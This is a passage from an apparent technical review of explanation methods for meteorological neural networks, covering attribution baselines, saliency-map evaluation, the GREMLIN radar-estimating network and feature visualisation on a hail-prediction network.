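The researchers then applied the methods to a network for which the correct explanation was unknown. The network classified simulated weather maps as containing zero, one, or at least two atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, and was right 62% of the time. In a correctly classified example with two rivers, the gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and the z-rule produced explanation maps too noisy to read. The composite rule and Deep SHAP clearly highlighted the winds along both rivers. This is encouraging, but the experts' outlines of the rivers could not be treated as the correct explanation, because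 the network may have used patterns outside them.

### Contribution compared with what?

Contributions also depend on the baseline, the value each input is compared with, which is easy to overlook. If y = 3x and x is 2, the contribution of x is 6 with a baseline of 0, 3 with a baseline of 1, and 0 with a baseline of 2. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gives the general rule for a linear model as weight × (input − baseline).

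Researchers trained a network to estimate the global average temperature from a map of one simulated year. The target temperature is averaged over many simulations, so the network has to ignore natural fluctuations such as El Niño. The network predicted 15.4°C for 2022, and the researchers explained this prediction relative to four baselines.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Main areas highlighted |
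|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The first row explains why the Earth is not at 0°C, and the second explains why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. Both are valid, but someone who used the first baseline to study global warming would overlook the Himalayas. A world at exactly 0°C everywhere is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it is an extrapolation.

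Input times gradient and most forms of relevance propagation implicitly use zero as the baseline. In the shapes benchmark, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to keep the predictions the same. The shapes now had the value 0 and the background −1, so these methods assigned no contribution to the insides of the shapes and highlighted mainly their outlines. Converting temperatures from kelvin to Celsius could have a similar effect. Researchers also often standardise inputs so that zero is the average value, and these methods then assign no contribution to an average pixel, even if it matters.

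### What starts a storm depends on the baseline

*Physically Explainable Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Using GOES-16 Satellite Observations* shows the effect of the baseline for a network that uses seven infrared channels to predict whether a new storm will appear in a 48 by 48 km patch. The labels come from radar and mark where an echo of at least 35 dBZ first appears, with no such echo nearby in the preceding minutes. The data cover the US Great Plains in June and July 2020 and June 2021.

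For forecasts ten minutes ahead, the network had a critical success index of 0.72 and a false alarm ratio of 24%, compared with 0.67 and 30% for a logistic regression on the same pixels. The index makes both models look more skilful than they were, because 58% of the patches contained a new storm and predicting one every time would have scored 0.58. For forecasts 60 minutes ahead, the network had lost most of its lead over the regression.

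To explain the 100 best hits, the researchers replaced groups of pixels with pixels from each of three baselines in turn and measured how the prediction changed.

The first was a blend of patches to which the network gave a probability of 50%, so it was fairly moist and had a weak cold spot in the middle. With this blend as the reference, the strongest contributions came from differences in moisture around the growing cloud, at low and middle levels of the atmosphere, and from the temperature change at the cloud's edge.

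The second baseline was a uniform scene as warm as the warmest pixel in the patch. With this baseline, the height of the cloud top mattered most, along with the cloud's edge and signs of its top turning to ice. The third was a uniform scene as warm as the warmest pixel in any of the 100 patches. Cloud height and cloud cover still mattered with this baseline, as did moisture at low levels.

The network, the patches and the method were the same for all three baselines. A uniform warm scene has no cloud, so cloud would be expected to contribute a great deal by comparison. The first baseline is closer to a forecaster's problem of telling clouds that are about to become storms from those that are not. The result with that baseline supports the claim that the network uses differences in moisture, but only relative to an artificial blend that the researchers adjusted until the network gave it 50%.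 The cloud's edge stood out with two of the three baselines, so its prominence is less likely to be a product of either one.

The explanation maps for the worst false alarms were much like those for the best hits. The researchers suspect that the network cannot distinguish clouds that drift into the patch from clouds that grow there. Its input covers only one moment, so it does not directly show how the clouds got there.

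### Scoring maps without a known answer

For most real networks, researchers can only check whether an explanation map has the properties a good explanation should have. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues measured five such properties in *Finding the right XAI method* (2023). Their networks had to identify which decade between 1920 and 2080 a simulated temperature map came from. A fully connected network was right 67% of the time and a small convolutional network 71%.

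The scores compare each method with a map of random numbers, so 0 means no better than random and 1 is perfect. The table gives the best-scoring methods. "Contribution methods" multiply by the input or divide up the prediction, and "gradient methods" are the plain gradient and versions of it averaged over added noise.

| Property | Test | Best, fully connected network | Best, convolutional network |
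|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Slight noise in the input should hardly change the map | All similar, 0.85–0.93 | Composite rule |
| Faithfulness | Replacing the highest-ranked pixels should quickly change the prediction | Input times gradient, integrated gradients, z-rule | The same three |
| Randomisation | Altering the network's weights should change the map | Gradient methods | Gradient methods |
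| Complexity | A few pixels should carry most of the total | Contribution methods | Most contribution methods, narrowly |
| Localisation | The highest-ranked pixels should lie in a region chosen beforehand | Positive-only rule | FusionGrad, a gradient method |

No method ranked first in every comparison. The gradient methods were the least faithful on the fully connected network, and the positive-only rule had the worst randomisation score. Even methods with the same baseline could disagree. For the year 2068, Deep SHAP and the z-rule both used a baseline of zero but gave some areas opposite signs.

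A low score does not always mean that the map is wrong. To test localisation, Bommer and colleagues chose a part of the North Atlantic that is expected to cool as the world warms. Every method scored low there, and they point out that the networks may not have learned to use that region, or that they may have drawn its boundaries badly themselves. This test has the weakness described at the start of the section, since a method scores well by highlighting what experts expect. The complexity test has a similar problem, because a network may actually use many weak signals spread over the globe.

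*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* also raises objections to robustness and faithfulness. Near a tipping point, a tiny change in the weather can lead to a very different outcome, so an accurate map should change abruptly. Replacing individual pixels can produce weather that could not occur, the same problem as with altered photographs. The paper suggests instead changing whole structures together, such as a storm's wind and pressure fields.

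Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, compared three explanation methods on networks that recognise landforms, and asked whether the highlighted areas matched the features people use. The first was integrated gradients. The second, occlusion, slides a black patch across the image and records how far the predicted probability falls. The third, Grad-CAM, combines the maps from the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its gradient, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

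The three methods can disagree about the same landform for technical reasons. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse because pooling has shrunk the layer it uses, so the highlighted area may miss the object's true position. Occlusion can underrate a feature, such as a crater's rim, when the rest of the image is enough for the prediction. A match or mismatch with what people look for can therefore come from the method as well as the network.

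### The randomised-weights check

The randomisation test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same after the replacement cannot show what the trained network learned. Hsu and Li cite this work as a warning that some gradient-based methods can give the same result for an untrained network as for a trained one. That possibility was a good reason to distrust judgements of the maps by eye.

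Researchers disagree about how to interpret a low score, because a method can do badly on the test even when its maps describe the model correctly. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 10 and 1, and a linear model has weights 1 and 2. Input times gradient gives the pixels 10 and 2. If random weights of 2 and 1 replace the trained ones, it gives 20 and 1. Each map is correct for its model, but the two look alike because the image is the same. Both mostly highlight the first pixel, so the method would score low. The plain gradient changes from (1, 2) to (2, 1) and passes easily.

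The example may partly explain why Bommer and colleagues found that gradient methods had the best randomisation scores, while methods that multiply by the input were more faithful.

The randomisation test can expose a method that ignores the network, but a high score does not show that a method describes the network well. A method that drew fresh random numbers each time would pass perfectly, because its map would always change. Bommer and colleagues therefore had to keep their random comparison map fixed for this test, or it would have scored very well. They recommended the z-rule for their fully connected network despite its lower randomisation score, and advised using a gradient method alongside it.

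### From artificial problems to real networks

The composite rule shows how poorly a ranking of explanation methods can carry over from one problem to another. It was the most accurate method on circles and squares, but it had low faithfulness on the convolutional network that recognised decades. Bommer and colleagues think it gives up accuracy for a simpler, more stable map. The two studies also used very different networks, and the one Bommer and colleagues used had a single convolutional layer. They combined different propagation rules under the name "composite" too, so they did not test quite the same method.

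Part of the disagreement between explanation methods disappears when each is compared with a reference for the quantity it estimates. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, an evaluation from August 2026, makes this comparison for a network that forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system. The researchers used the system's equations to calculate a reference for each kind of method: the true gradient, the true gradient times the input, and the true gradient averaged along a path from a baseline. For every method except the positive-only rule, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference. The correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 when the reference was for another kind of method. Much of the apparent error may therefore come from comparing methods with quantities they don't estimate.

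The same paper reviews a comparison by Tian and colleagues (2026) in which the explanation looked implausible but described the model correctly. They calculated exact gradients for GraphCast, an AI weather model, and compared them with those of a conventional physics-based model. GraphCast's sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too high, and its gradients lacked the expected pattern upwind. Because the gradients were correct, the fault lay in what GraphCast had learned, though an expert might have blamed the explanation method. Not every AI weather model has this fault. For the storm Xynthia, another AI model and a physics-based one both picked out the same narrow band of moisture.

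The targets in the benchmarks by Mamalakis and colleagues are also sums, whereas a storm network may count bubbling only on cold cloud. Suppose the network's output is coldness times bubbling, and both are 1. Setting either to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature a contribution of 1, for a total of 2. Input times gradient gives the same result, while integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5. There is no single correct way to divide the credit for a product, so a method's score on sums is weak evidence of how well it handles one.

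Researchers could make the artificial problem more like the real one by keeping the satellite images and the network's design but calculating new labels from the images. For example, a label could be the number of pixels that are both colder than 250 K and high in contrast. They would then know which features determine the label, although each feature's share of the credit would still depend on how credit is defined. But they would have to train a new network on those labels, and it might not work in the same way as the network they wanted to explain. Feeding artificial storms to the original network avoids this problem.

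## A radar-estimating network tested by removal, artificial storms and replacement

Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller (2020), in *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator*, tested GREMLIN, a network that estimates radar echoes from satellite images. They fed it artificial storms, retrained it with parts of its input missing, and erased the lightning from a real scene. Hilburn later replaced the network with a regression on named features. These tests give good evidence that GREMLIN's estimates depend on lightning and on how temperature varies around each pixel. The evidence that it recognises overshooting tops is much weaker. Later data showed that it often mistakes cold ground for cold cloud.

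### Inputs, training data and overall error

GREMLIN is meant to give weather models estimated radar echoes where there is no radar. A single infrared pixel is a poor substitute for radar because, under a thick enough cloud, heavier rain no longer changes the reading. Hilburn's dissertation *GREMLIN* (2023), which includes the revised version of the paper from 2021, puts this limit at about 20 to 25 dBZ by day and 0 to 5 dBZ at night.

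The network has four inputs: infrared images at 3.9, 6.9 and 10.3 micrometres, and a map of lightning over 15 minutes. The 6.9-micrometre channel responds to water vapour at middle levels of the atmosphere, while the other two mainly show the temperature of the cloud top or the ground. GREMLIN uses no visible images, so it works at night. But its pixels are 3 km wide, too coarse to show fine bubbling.

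The label for each pixel is the strongest echo at any height above it, taken from the same US radar product that Lee and colleagues used. Each training image covers 768 by 768 km. The images come from April to July 2019 and from areas east of 105°W with many reports of severe weather. The researchers used 1,798 images for training and 448 later ones for validation. Because they took an image every 15 minutes over six-hour periods, the 448 validation images cover only 18 storm periods.

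GREMLIN is small, with 47,457 parameters. Its first layer has 32 filters, each with 3 × 3 weights per input for four inputs, plus one constant, which makes 32 × (4 × 9 + 1) = 1,184 parameters. The next five layers have 32 × (32 × 9 + 1) = 9,248 each, and the last step, which combines 32 maps into one, has 33.

On the validation images, the root-mean-square error was 5.53 dBZ, and the estimates explained 74% of the variation in the radar values. GREMLIN detected 92% of pixels above 5 dBZ, 51% of those above 35 dBZ and 37% of those above 50 dBZ. It did much worse on strong echoes even though the researchers had weighted the loss heavily towards them. They multiplied each pixel's squared error by e^(5y⁴), where y is the radar value divided by 60. This weight is 1.4 at 30 dBZ, 4.9 at 45 dBZ and 148 at 60 dBZ.

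### Taking away the neighbouring pixels

The researchers tested whether GREMLIN needs information from surrounding pixels by training new versions with 1 by 1 filters instead of 3 by 3 filters. A 1 by 1 filter combines only the channels at a single pixel. *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* explains that the pooling and upsampling steps must also shrink to 1 by 1, since pooling would otherwise mix neighbouring pixels.

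In a scene from 2 July 2019, the version with 1 by 1 filters and only the 10.3 micrometre channel detected none of the echoes above 35 dBZ. With 3 by 3 filters and the same channel, the network detected 24% of them. The single-pixel version outlined the areas above 15 dBZ reasonably well, so it had learned to associate cold cloud with rain. But the coldest pixels often didn't have the strongest echoes.

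An invented example shows why the detection rate can be zero. Suppose one in ten pixels at 215 K has an echo of 45 dBZ and the rest have 20 dBZ. A network given only the temperature must estimate the same value for all of them, and the average, 22.5 dBZ, has the lowest squared error. GREMLIN's weighting raises this estimate to about 28 dBZ, still below 35 dBZ. To do better, the network needs information that distinguishes the one pixel from the other nine, such as a nearby cloud edge or lightning flash.

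This retraining experiment is fairly convincing because the loss of skill was large even though the new networks could adapt to the missing context. If GREMLIN had not used neighbouring pixels, a single-pixel network could have computed the same thing and scored as well. The single-pixel version also has only 5,473 parameters, but that should be plenty for a function of one to four numbers.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that GREMLIN's output depends on spatial context. It does not show which spatial feature matters, because it removes texture, sharp edges, the size of the cloud and the distance to its edge all at once.

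### How far the context reaches

Each of GREMLIN's output values can be affected by 48 by 48 input pixels, an area of 144 by 144 km. The central pixels usually have the most influence because they are connected to the output by more routes. With two stacked filters, each three pixels wide, the central pixel of a five-pixel strip has three routes to the output and each end pixel has only one. Training then adjusts the weights along each route.

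The effective receptive field is the area of the input that has a real effect on an output pixel. The researchers estimated it by calculating the gradient of one output pixel with respect to every input pixel. Such gradients are noisy, so the researchers averaged them over 100 runs, adding random noise to the input each time. The field was most spread out in the untrained network, became concentrated near the centre early in training, and had spread out again somewhat by the end.

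The researchers made the noise as large as the whole range of the inputs so that the result would depend less on the scene. As a result, the map describes the network's response to images that look little like clouds. It still gives a rough upper limit on the size of the features GREMLIN uses. The network cannot be using the overall shape of a storm system several hundred kilometres wide, and it probably relies mostly on features much smaller than 144 km, though the map cannot show what those features are.

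### Lightning withheld and lightning erased

The researchers also trained versions without some of the channels. For the strongest echoes, single-pixel versions without lightning data had errors of up to 25 dBZ. Adding lightning data reduced this to 15 dBZ, and adding neighbouring pixels as well reduced it to 12 dBZ. In the July scene, adding lightning data to the 3-by-3-pixel version with one infrared channel more than doubled the share of 35 dBZ echoes it detected.

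Lightning ought to help the network estimate radar reflectivity, because flashes and strong echoes both depend on the speed of the updraft, W. An updraft can hold up raindrops that fall no faster than it rises. A drop's fall speed grows with the square root of its diameter, so the largest drop an updraft can hold up has a diameter D proportional to W². Reflectivity, before conversion to the logarithmic dBZ scale, grows as D⁶, and therefore as W¹².

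For lightning, Hilburn treats the storm as a cloud of height H with opposite charges Q in its upper and lower parts. The voltage is proportional to Q/H and the current to QW/H, where W is the updraft speed, so the electrical power is proportional to Q²W/H². If the charge is proportional to the storm's volume, H³, and the updraft speed to its height, the power and the flash rate grow as W⁵. Doubling the updraft speed would then multiply the flash rate by 32 and the reflectivity by 4,096, an increase of 36 dBZ.

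In 100,178 scenes from 2020 to 2022, the average ratio between the two logarithms was close to the predicted 12/5, and GREMLIN's estimates showed much the same relationship. This is reassuring, but any network that reproduced the radar map well would also show this relationship.

For the next test, the researchers did not retrain the network. They made relevance maps for an output pixel near strong lightning. Relevance was high where the lightning was, in the infrared channels as well as in the lightning channel. When they set all the lightning values to zero, relevance moved to sharp cloud edges and very cold cloud tops. They found the same pattern in many other scenes.

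The 2020 preprint described a move to temperature gradients alone. The overall error differs between the two versions of the paper (5.29 and 5.53 dBZ), so the researchers may have retrained the network between them. Whether or not they did, the finding about cold tops was less stable than the one about edges.

Erasing lightning from GREMLIN's input gives better evidence of what the network relies on than training a new network without it. The change is also fairly natural, since cold cloud without lightning is common. But the researchers discuss how the relevance maps changed, rather than how much the estimated echoes changed. They also used the positive-only rule for relevance, which Mamalakis and colleagues found can show a pixel as raising an output that it lowered. The evidence that the output depends on lightning is stronger than the evidence for the claims about edges and cold tops.

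Saliency maps were even less informative. In nearly every scene, they showed only that adding lightning would raise the estimate, because even a small change in lightning had such a large effect on it.

*GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration at the Hazardous Weather Testbed* (Thiel, 2025) describes a cruder, accidental test, which happened in 2025 while US forecasters were using GREMLIN on live weather. For the first two weeks, a scaling error made the lightning values too low, by a factor of two in one version and ten in another, which lowered the estimated echoes. The faster version's estimates also jumped up and down where flashes were infrequent, especially in stratiform rain. It used one-minute lightning totals, whereas the original network had been trained on 15-minute totals. After the developers switched to five-minute totals, no forecaster mentioned the jumps again. This fits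 a network that depends heavily on whether there is any lightning nearby, although the scaling and the weather changed too.

### Storms made of two ellipses

Real clouds differ in many ways at once, so the researchers built artificial ones to study the effect of sharp edges. Each has a large cold ellipse for the anvil and a small, colder one for the overshooting top. For a circular patch, the coldness at distance r from the centre is

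coldness = A × exp(−(r² / 2S²)^p),

where A sets how cold the patch is, S its size and p the sharpness of its edge. With p = 1, this is an ordinary bell curve. With a high p, the patch is almost uniformly cold and ends abruptly. The table shows the effect for an anvil with S = 30 pixels, the size in the storm that produced the strongest response.

| Sharpness p | Radius of the part with at least 90% of full coldness | Distance over which coldness falls from 90% to 10% |
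|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 km | 152 km |
| 4 | 96 km | 45 km |
| 10 | 114 km | 19 km |

The researchers tried more than 45,000 combinations of settings and recorded the strongest echo that GREMLIN produced for each. The storms that produced the strongest echoes had sharp edges on both ellipses and a small overshooting top near the edge of a much larger anvil. Echoes of 35 dBZ appeared only when the sharpness was at least 1 for the anvil or at least 4 for the overshooting top. Shapes that produced weak echoes tended not to look like real storms. The researchers concluded that GREMLIN had learned what realistic overshooting tops look like.

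The experiment changed the input and measured the trained network's output, so it is direct evidence that the output depends on the shape of the cold area. It is the closest published experiment to the edge-softening test that IntenseStormNet still lacks. But raising p changes the edge and also enlarges the coldest part of the anvil, which covers more than seven times as much area at p = 10 as at p = 1 (see table). Some of the stronger response may therefore come from the extra cold cloud. A fairer comparison would adjust S for each value of p to keep the area of very cold cloud the same.

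The evidence that GREMLIN recognises overshooting tops is weaker still. The pattern in the most effective artificial storm has the layout of an overshooting top, but its inner ellipse is a nearly uniform disc about 64 km across, whereas real overshooting tops are seldom more than about 15 km across. If the published values of A are on the network's own input scale, as they appear to be, the disc is also 50 degrees colder than the anvil, a far larger difference than in most real storms.

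Hilburn and his co-authors accept that a cleverly constructed input might still fool the network. Their search varied at most 14 numbers, seven for each ellipse, while a full input contains 262,144 (256 × 256 × 4). The network's weak response to odd-looking ellipses therefore doesn't show how it would respond to most other odd images.

*Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* also reports that feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts pixels freely to strengthen an output, always produced adversarial examples when tried on GREMLIN. These are images that activate the network strongly without resembling real weather. GREMLIN can evidently be fooled, and the ellipses avoided this mainly because they could only form storm-like shapes.

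### A regression on 64 named features

In *Interpretable GREMLIN*, the second study in the dissertation, Hilburn tried to reproduce the network's skill with features that people can name. Four small filters, with weights fixed in advance, produce these features. One leaves the image unchanged, two measure how steeply it changes from west to east and from south to north, and the fourth compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. This fourth filter is a two-dimensional version of the bump filter (−1, 2, −1) with the sign reversed.

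Hilburn applied the filters to each of the four inputs at four levels of detail, from the original 3 km pixels to blocks 24 km wide. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 numbers for each pixel. A regression then estimates the echo as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers, their squares and the products of every pair:

estimate = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

The first sum has 64 terms and the second has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080, for a total of 2,144. Before the regression, Hilburn raised each input to a power that made its average relationship with the radar echo closer to a straight line. For lightning the power was 0.102, so a value at 1% of the scale's maximum becomes 0.63. This suggests that the presence of lightning matters much more than the amount.

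For comparison, Hilburn also gave the 64 features to a small dense network.

| | GREMLIN | Dense network on 64 features | Regression on 64 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 47,457 | 3,169 | 2,144 |
| Root-mean-square error | Lowest | Somewhat higher | Somewhat higher |
| Critical success index | Highest overall skill | Close to GREMLIN | Close, except for the strongest echoes |
| Area of weak echoes | Slightly too large | Larger still | Larger still |
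| Area of strong echoes | Slightly too large | Nearly the same as GREMLIN | Too small |

The regression comes close to GREMLIN's performance with about 1/22 as many parameters. Four simple filters are therefore enough to reproduce most of GREMLIN's skill, without a special detector for overshooting tops. GREMLIN may still have one, since the regression did worse on the strongest echoes, where such a detector would be most useful.

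### Five strategies the relevance maps missed

The relevance maps had suggested that the network used three strategies: looking for lightning, very cold cloud and sharp temperature gradients. Hilburn used the 64 features to identify five more strategies. *Understanding Spatial Context in Convolutional Neural Networks using Explainable Methods* (2023), the published version of the study, concludes that the earlier explanations had missed these five.

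| What is compared | Where echoes were stronger | Hilburn's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | Near gradients facing southwest | The wind spreads the anvil downwind and leaves a sharper edge on the other side |
| Fine and coarse detail | At cold pixels that look warmer at coarse detail | The strongest echoes lie a short way inside the cloud's edge |
| 3.9 and 10.3 micrometres | Below 210 K at 10.3 but above 275 K at 3.9 | Thin high cloud hides gaps between storms at 10.3 but not at 3.9 |
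| 6.9 and 10.3 micrometres | Where the two are similar, or 6.9 is warmer | The cloud is very tall and may reach the stratosphere |
| 10.3 micrometres and lightning | Where cold cloud and lightning occur together | Cold cloud alone may be thin, and light from a flash can reflect off low cloud nearby |

Relevance maps would miss these strategies. They show one scene at a time, so a general preference for southwest edges would not stand out. They also show each channel separately, which makes it hard to see that a combination of two channels matters. The lightning experiment was an early hint of the last strategy, because erasing the lightning changed how relevance was spread over the infrared images.

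However, Hilburn found the strategies by sorting pixels according to one or two features and averaging GREMLIN's estimates in each group. The radar measurements showed similar patterns. Any accurate network will reproduce a pattern that exists in the radar data, whether or not it uses the features chosen for sorting. Suppose a network uses only lightning, and lightning in the training storms is most common near southwest edges. Its estimates will be higher near those edges, and the averages will make it look as if it uses direction.

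The five strategies are therefore plausible guesses about GREMLIN itself. The averages do not show that its output depends on any of them, or even that its internal values represent them, which would take a probe to establish. To test gradient direction, researchers could flip the input left to right, as with the bubbling-cloud network, and then flip the output map back. The map would be nearly the same if the network ignored direction, but its echoes would be weaker or in different places if the network had learned to expect southwest edges.

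### Can a close substitute explain the original?

Hilburn acknowledges the main objection, that different models can perform equally well for different reasons (the Rashomon effect). Hilburn replies that GREMLIN, the two simpler models and the radar data all show similar averages. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three models were fitted to the same radar data and would be expected to share its patterns.

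The regression is sometimes no clearer than the network. The boosting machine of Mitchell and colleagues has only three inputs and is easy to inspect, but nobody can make sense of the regression's 2,144 weights by reading them. Many features also overlap. If two features are almost always equal, weights of 1 and 1 give nearly the same estimates as 101 and −99. When both features are 0.5, each pair of weights gives 1. If the first feature rises to 0.51 and the second stays at 0.5, the estimates become 1.01 and 2.01. Hilburn reports that the full regression is extremely sensitive in this way and would need further work before anyone used it for forecasting.

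*Understanding Spatial Context in Convolutional Neural Networks using Explainable Methods* describes the regression as offering guarantees about how the model will respond to new inputs. The regression's formula can be used to calculate all of its own responses, but not those of GREMLIN, which applies filters to the results of other filters. Their estimates also differed over time, with the area of strong echoes fluctuating least from one image to the next in GREMLIN's.

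The substitute would be better evidence if Hilburn had fitted it to GREMLIN's estimates instead of the radar measurements. The most useful comparison would then be on pixels where GREMLIN is wrong. If the substitute made the same mistakes and responded in the same way to erased lightning and artificial storms, we could reasonably treat it as a description of the network. Similar accuracy alone shows that the named features are sufficient for the task, but not that GREMLIN computes them. They are not sufficient for every task, since Hilburn could not use the same method to match the skill of another network, which sharpens microwave satellite images.

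### Cold ground and warm storms

The clearest evidence about how GREMLIN identifies "cold cloud" came from weather it had not been trained on. Hilburn ran it on the 100,178 scenes from 2020 to 2022, covering every season and the whole contiguous United States. In summer, the typical error over the Great Plains was 3 to 4 dBZ. Errors were much larger in winter, particularly in the north, where GREMLIN produced echoes over cold ground. When the air near the surface was colder than 250 K (−23 °C), its estimates were on average more than 20 dBZ too high.

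In the training data, which ran from April to July, a very cold pixel was nearly always high cloud, so GREMLIN had no need to learn to tell cold cloud from cold ground. When experts describe a cold cloud top, they mean a cloud, but GREMLIN had partly learned to respond to cold alone. This counts against the strongest claim, that the network had learned the same feature experts use, even though its use of cold cloud had looked sensible in the relevance maps.

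Simple corrections did not solve the problem. Hilburn tried subtracting the average error for each surface temperature, which removed many false echoes but also too many real ones. Changing the temperature scale to match the season removed most winter echoes.

The opposite conflict occurs when a strong storm has a fairly warm top. Forecasters in the 2025 trial saw such storms in central Illinois on 20 May. The storms were not very tall, and GREMLIN's echoes were much weaker than they should have been, even after lightning began. The scaling error was still lowering the lightning values then and may have contributed, but one would expect this result from a network that relies heavily on cold tops.

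The relationship between lightning and radar echoes also differs by region. In Florida, which was not in the original data set, the summer error was 5 to 6 dBZ. Lightning is more frequent there than in the rest of the country, which led to more false alarms. Across the country, the relationship varied most closely with the amount of moisture in the air, which GREMLIN does not receive. Hilburn planned a second version with moisture, temperature and more satellite channels as inputs.

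### Use by forecasters, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, CIRA, the research institute at Colorado State University where Hilburn works, put GREMLIN's images for the whole area seen by two GOES satellites on a public website (CIRA, 2024). The version in the 2025 trial still used the original four inputs. Thiel collected 59 daily ratings, of which 13 were very or extremely useful, 20 moderately useful, and 26 slightly useful or not useful at all. The ratings depended strongly on the radar coverage forecasters had. When coverage was terrible or absent, every rating was moderately useful or better.

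Many of them found the images too smooth, partly because the network was trained on squared error. If a 50 dBZ core is equally likely to be in either of two pixels and the other pixel has no echo, the estimate that minimises the expected squared error is 25 dBZ in both. CIRA (2025) describes a paper from that year on measuring the sharpness of weather images, which uses GREMLIN as one of its examples.

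People still saw familiar features in GREMLIN's smooth output. During a simulated shift on 8 May 2025, one team thought it showed a possible hook, the curved radar echo that often marks a rotating storm. They issued a severe thunderstorm warning that mentioned a possible tornado. Hilburn had cautioned against reading much into such details, because none of the models reproduced the fine structure of the radar map. GREMLIN might conceivably have learned that certain cloud tops go with hooks, but no one has tested this.

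According to CIRA (2025), forecasters first used GREMLIN for real severe weather warnings on 30 May 2025, when an outbreak of damaging winds struck West Virginia while a radar there was out of service for maintenance. About a month later, the US Weather Prediction Center added GREMLIN to its forecasters' workstations. Within days, two of the forecasters had cited it for a part of West Texas with a gap in radar coverage (CIRA, 2025).

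GREMLIN also seems useful for its original purpose. Hilburn reports experiments in which its echoes replaced real radar data at the start of weather forecasts. These forecasts were about as good as those using real radar data over the country as a whole, and better in the west, where radar coverage is poor. This supports using GREMLIN's estimates there, though it does not show which features produced them.

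The NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed's *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration Proposal* does not list GREMLIN among the products for the testbed's 2026 trial. CIRA's undated project page, *GOES Radar Estimation via Machine Learning to Inform NWP (GREMLIN)*, gives the next goal as extending GREMLIN to Japanese, Korean and European satellites. This would add regions where the usual wind direction, the amount of lightning and the height of storms all differ from those in the training data, and would be a good opportunity to test whether GREMLIN uses the direction of cloud edges.

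## Single neurons that respond to types of hailstorm

Feature visualisation on GREMLIN produced only images that activated the network strongly but did not resemble weather. The method worked better on a network that predicts hail. Gagne and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for spatial analysis of severe hailstorms*, used it to create an artificial storm with conditions that meteorologists associate with large hail. They also found that different neurons (the network's individual units) responded to different types of storm, although nobody had labelled the types. The artificial storm is fairly good evidence that the network learned some of the known physics of hail. The claim about storm types depends more on human judgement, and later work on other networks suggests that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

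### A network trained on simulated hail

The storms came from an ensemble (a set of slightly different simulations of the same weather) that the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) ran for 3 May to 3 June 2016. Each example covered a 96 by 96 km patch around one simulated storm and included maps of wind, temperature and moisture at several heights. The network had to predict whether the storm would drop hail larger than 25 mm within the next hour. A formula in the simulation estimated the hail size, so the labels did not depend on anyone's opinion of the storms.

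Gagne and colleagues compared the network with two logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total to a probability. One used only the average of each map. The other used principal components, numbers that describe how strongly a map resembles each of a few recurring patterns.

The researchers scored the forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for large hail, 0 for none). The Brier skill score compares this error with that of always forecasting the average frequency:

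Brier skill score = 1 − (error of the model / error of the constant forecast).

For example, if 10% of storms produce large hail, always forecasting 10% gives an error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. A model with an error of 0.045 has a skill score of 0.5. The hail network scored higher than both regressions on this measure and on the area under the ROC curve, and the differences were statistically significant.

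All the storms came from the same month, so the comparison cannot show how well the network would do in another season. The network did better than the regression that used averages, which suggests that it used the spatial arrangement of wind, temperature and moisture. But it could also combine inputs in ways neither regression could, so spatial arrangement may not explain the whole difference.

### How to build a storm that activates a neuron

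Feature visualisation adjusts the input to a trained network while keeping the weights fixed, the reverse of training. The researcher chooses a neuron, which can be the final output, and a target activation. Starting from a blank input or a real storm, the computer calculates how a small change in each input value would affect the gap between the activation and the target. It then shifts every value slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats the process until the activation reaches the target.

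The bump filter (−1, 2, −1) can serve as a one-neuron network. The table shows the process for a target of 6, starting first from a blank strip and then from a real strip that brightens steadily.

| Steps taken | From a blank strip | From a real strip | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (5, 7, 9) | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.6, 1.2, −0.6) | (4.4, 8.2, 8.4) | 3.6 |
| 2 | (−0.84, 1.68, −0.84) | (4.16, 8.68, 8.16) | 5.04 |
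| Many | (−1, 2, −1) | (4, 9, 8) | 6 |

Both runs add the same bump. The second result is also bright and slopes upwards, but those properties come from the starting strip and don't affect the filter's response. Someone who saw only the finished strip could easily conclude that the neuron prefers bright, sloping cloud, so it is safer to compare the finished strip with the starting one.

In a convolutional network, the results can also contain a checkerboard pattern that has nothing to do with weather. Suppose a filter covers three pixels and moves two pixels at a time along a strip of seven. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice. If all the weights are 1, the gradient is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1), and repeated steps add this alternating pattern to the input. Smoothing reduces the pattern. For example, replacing each of the five middle values with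 the average of itself and its two neighbours gives about (1.3, 1.3, 1.7, 1.3, 1.3).
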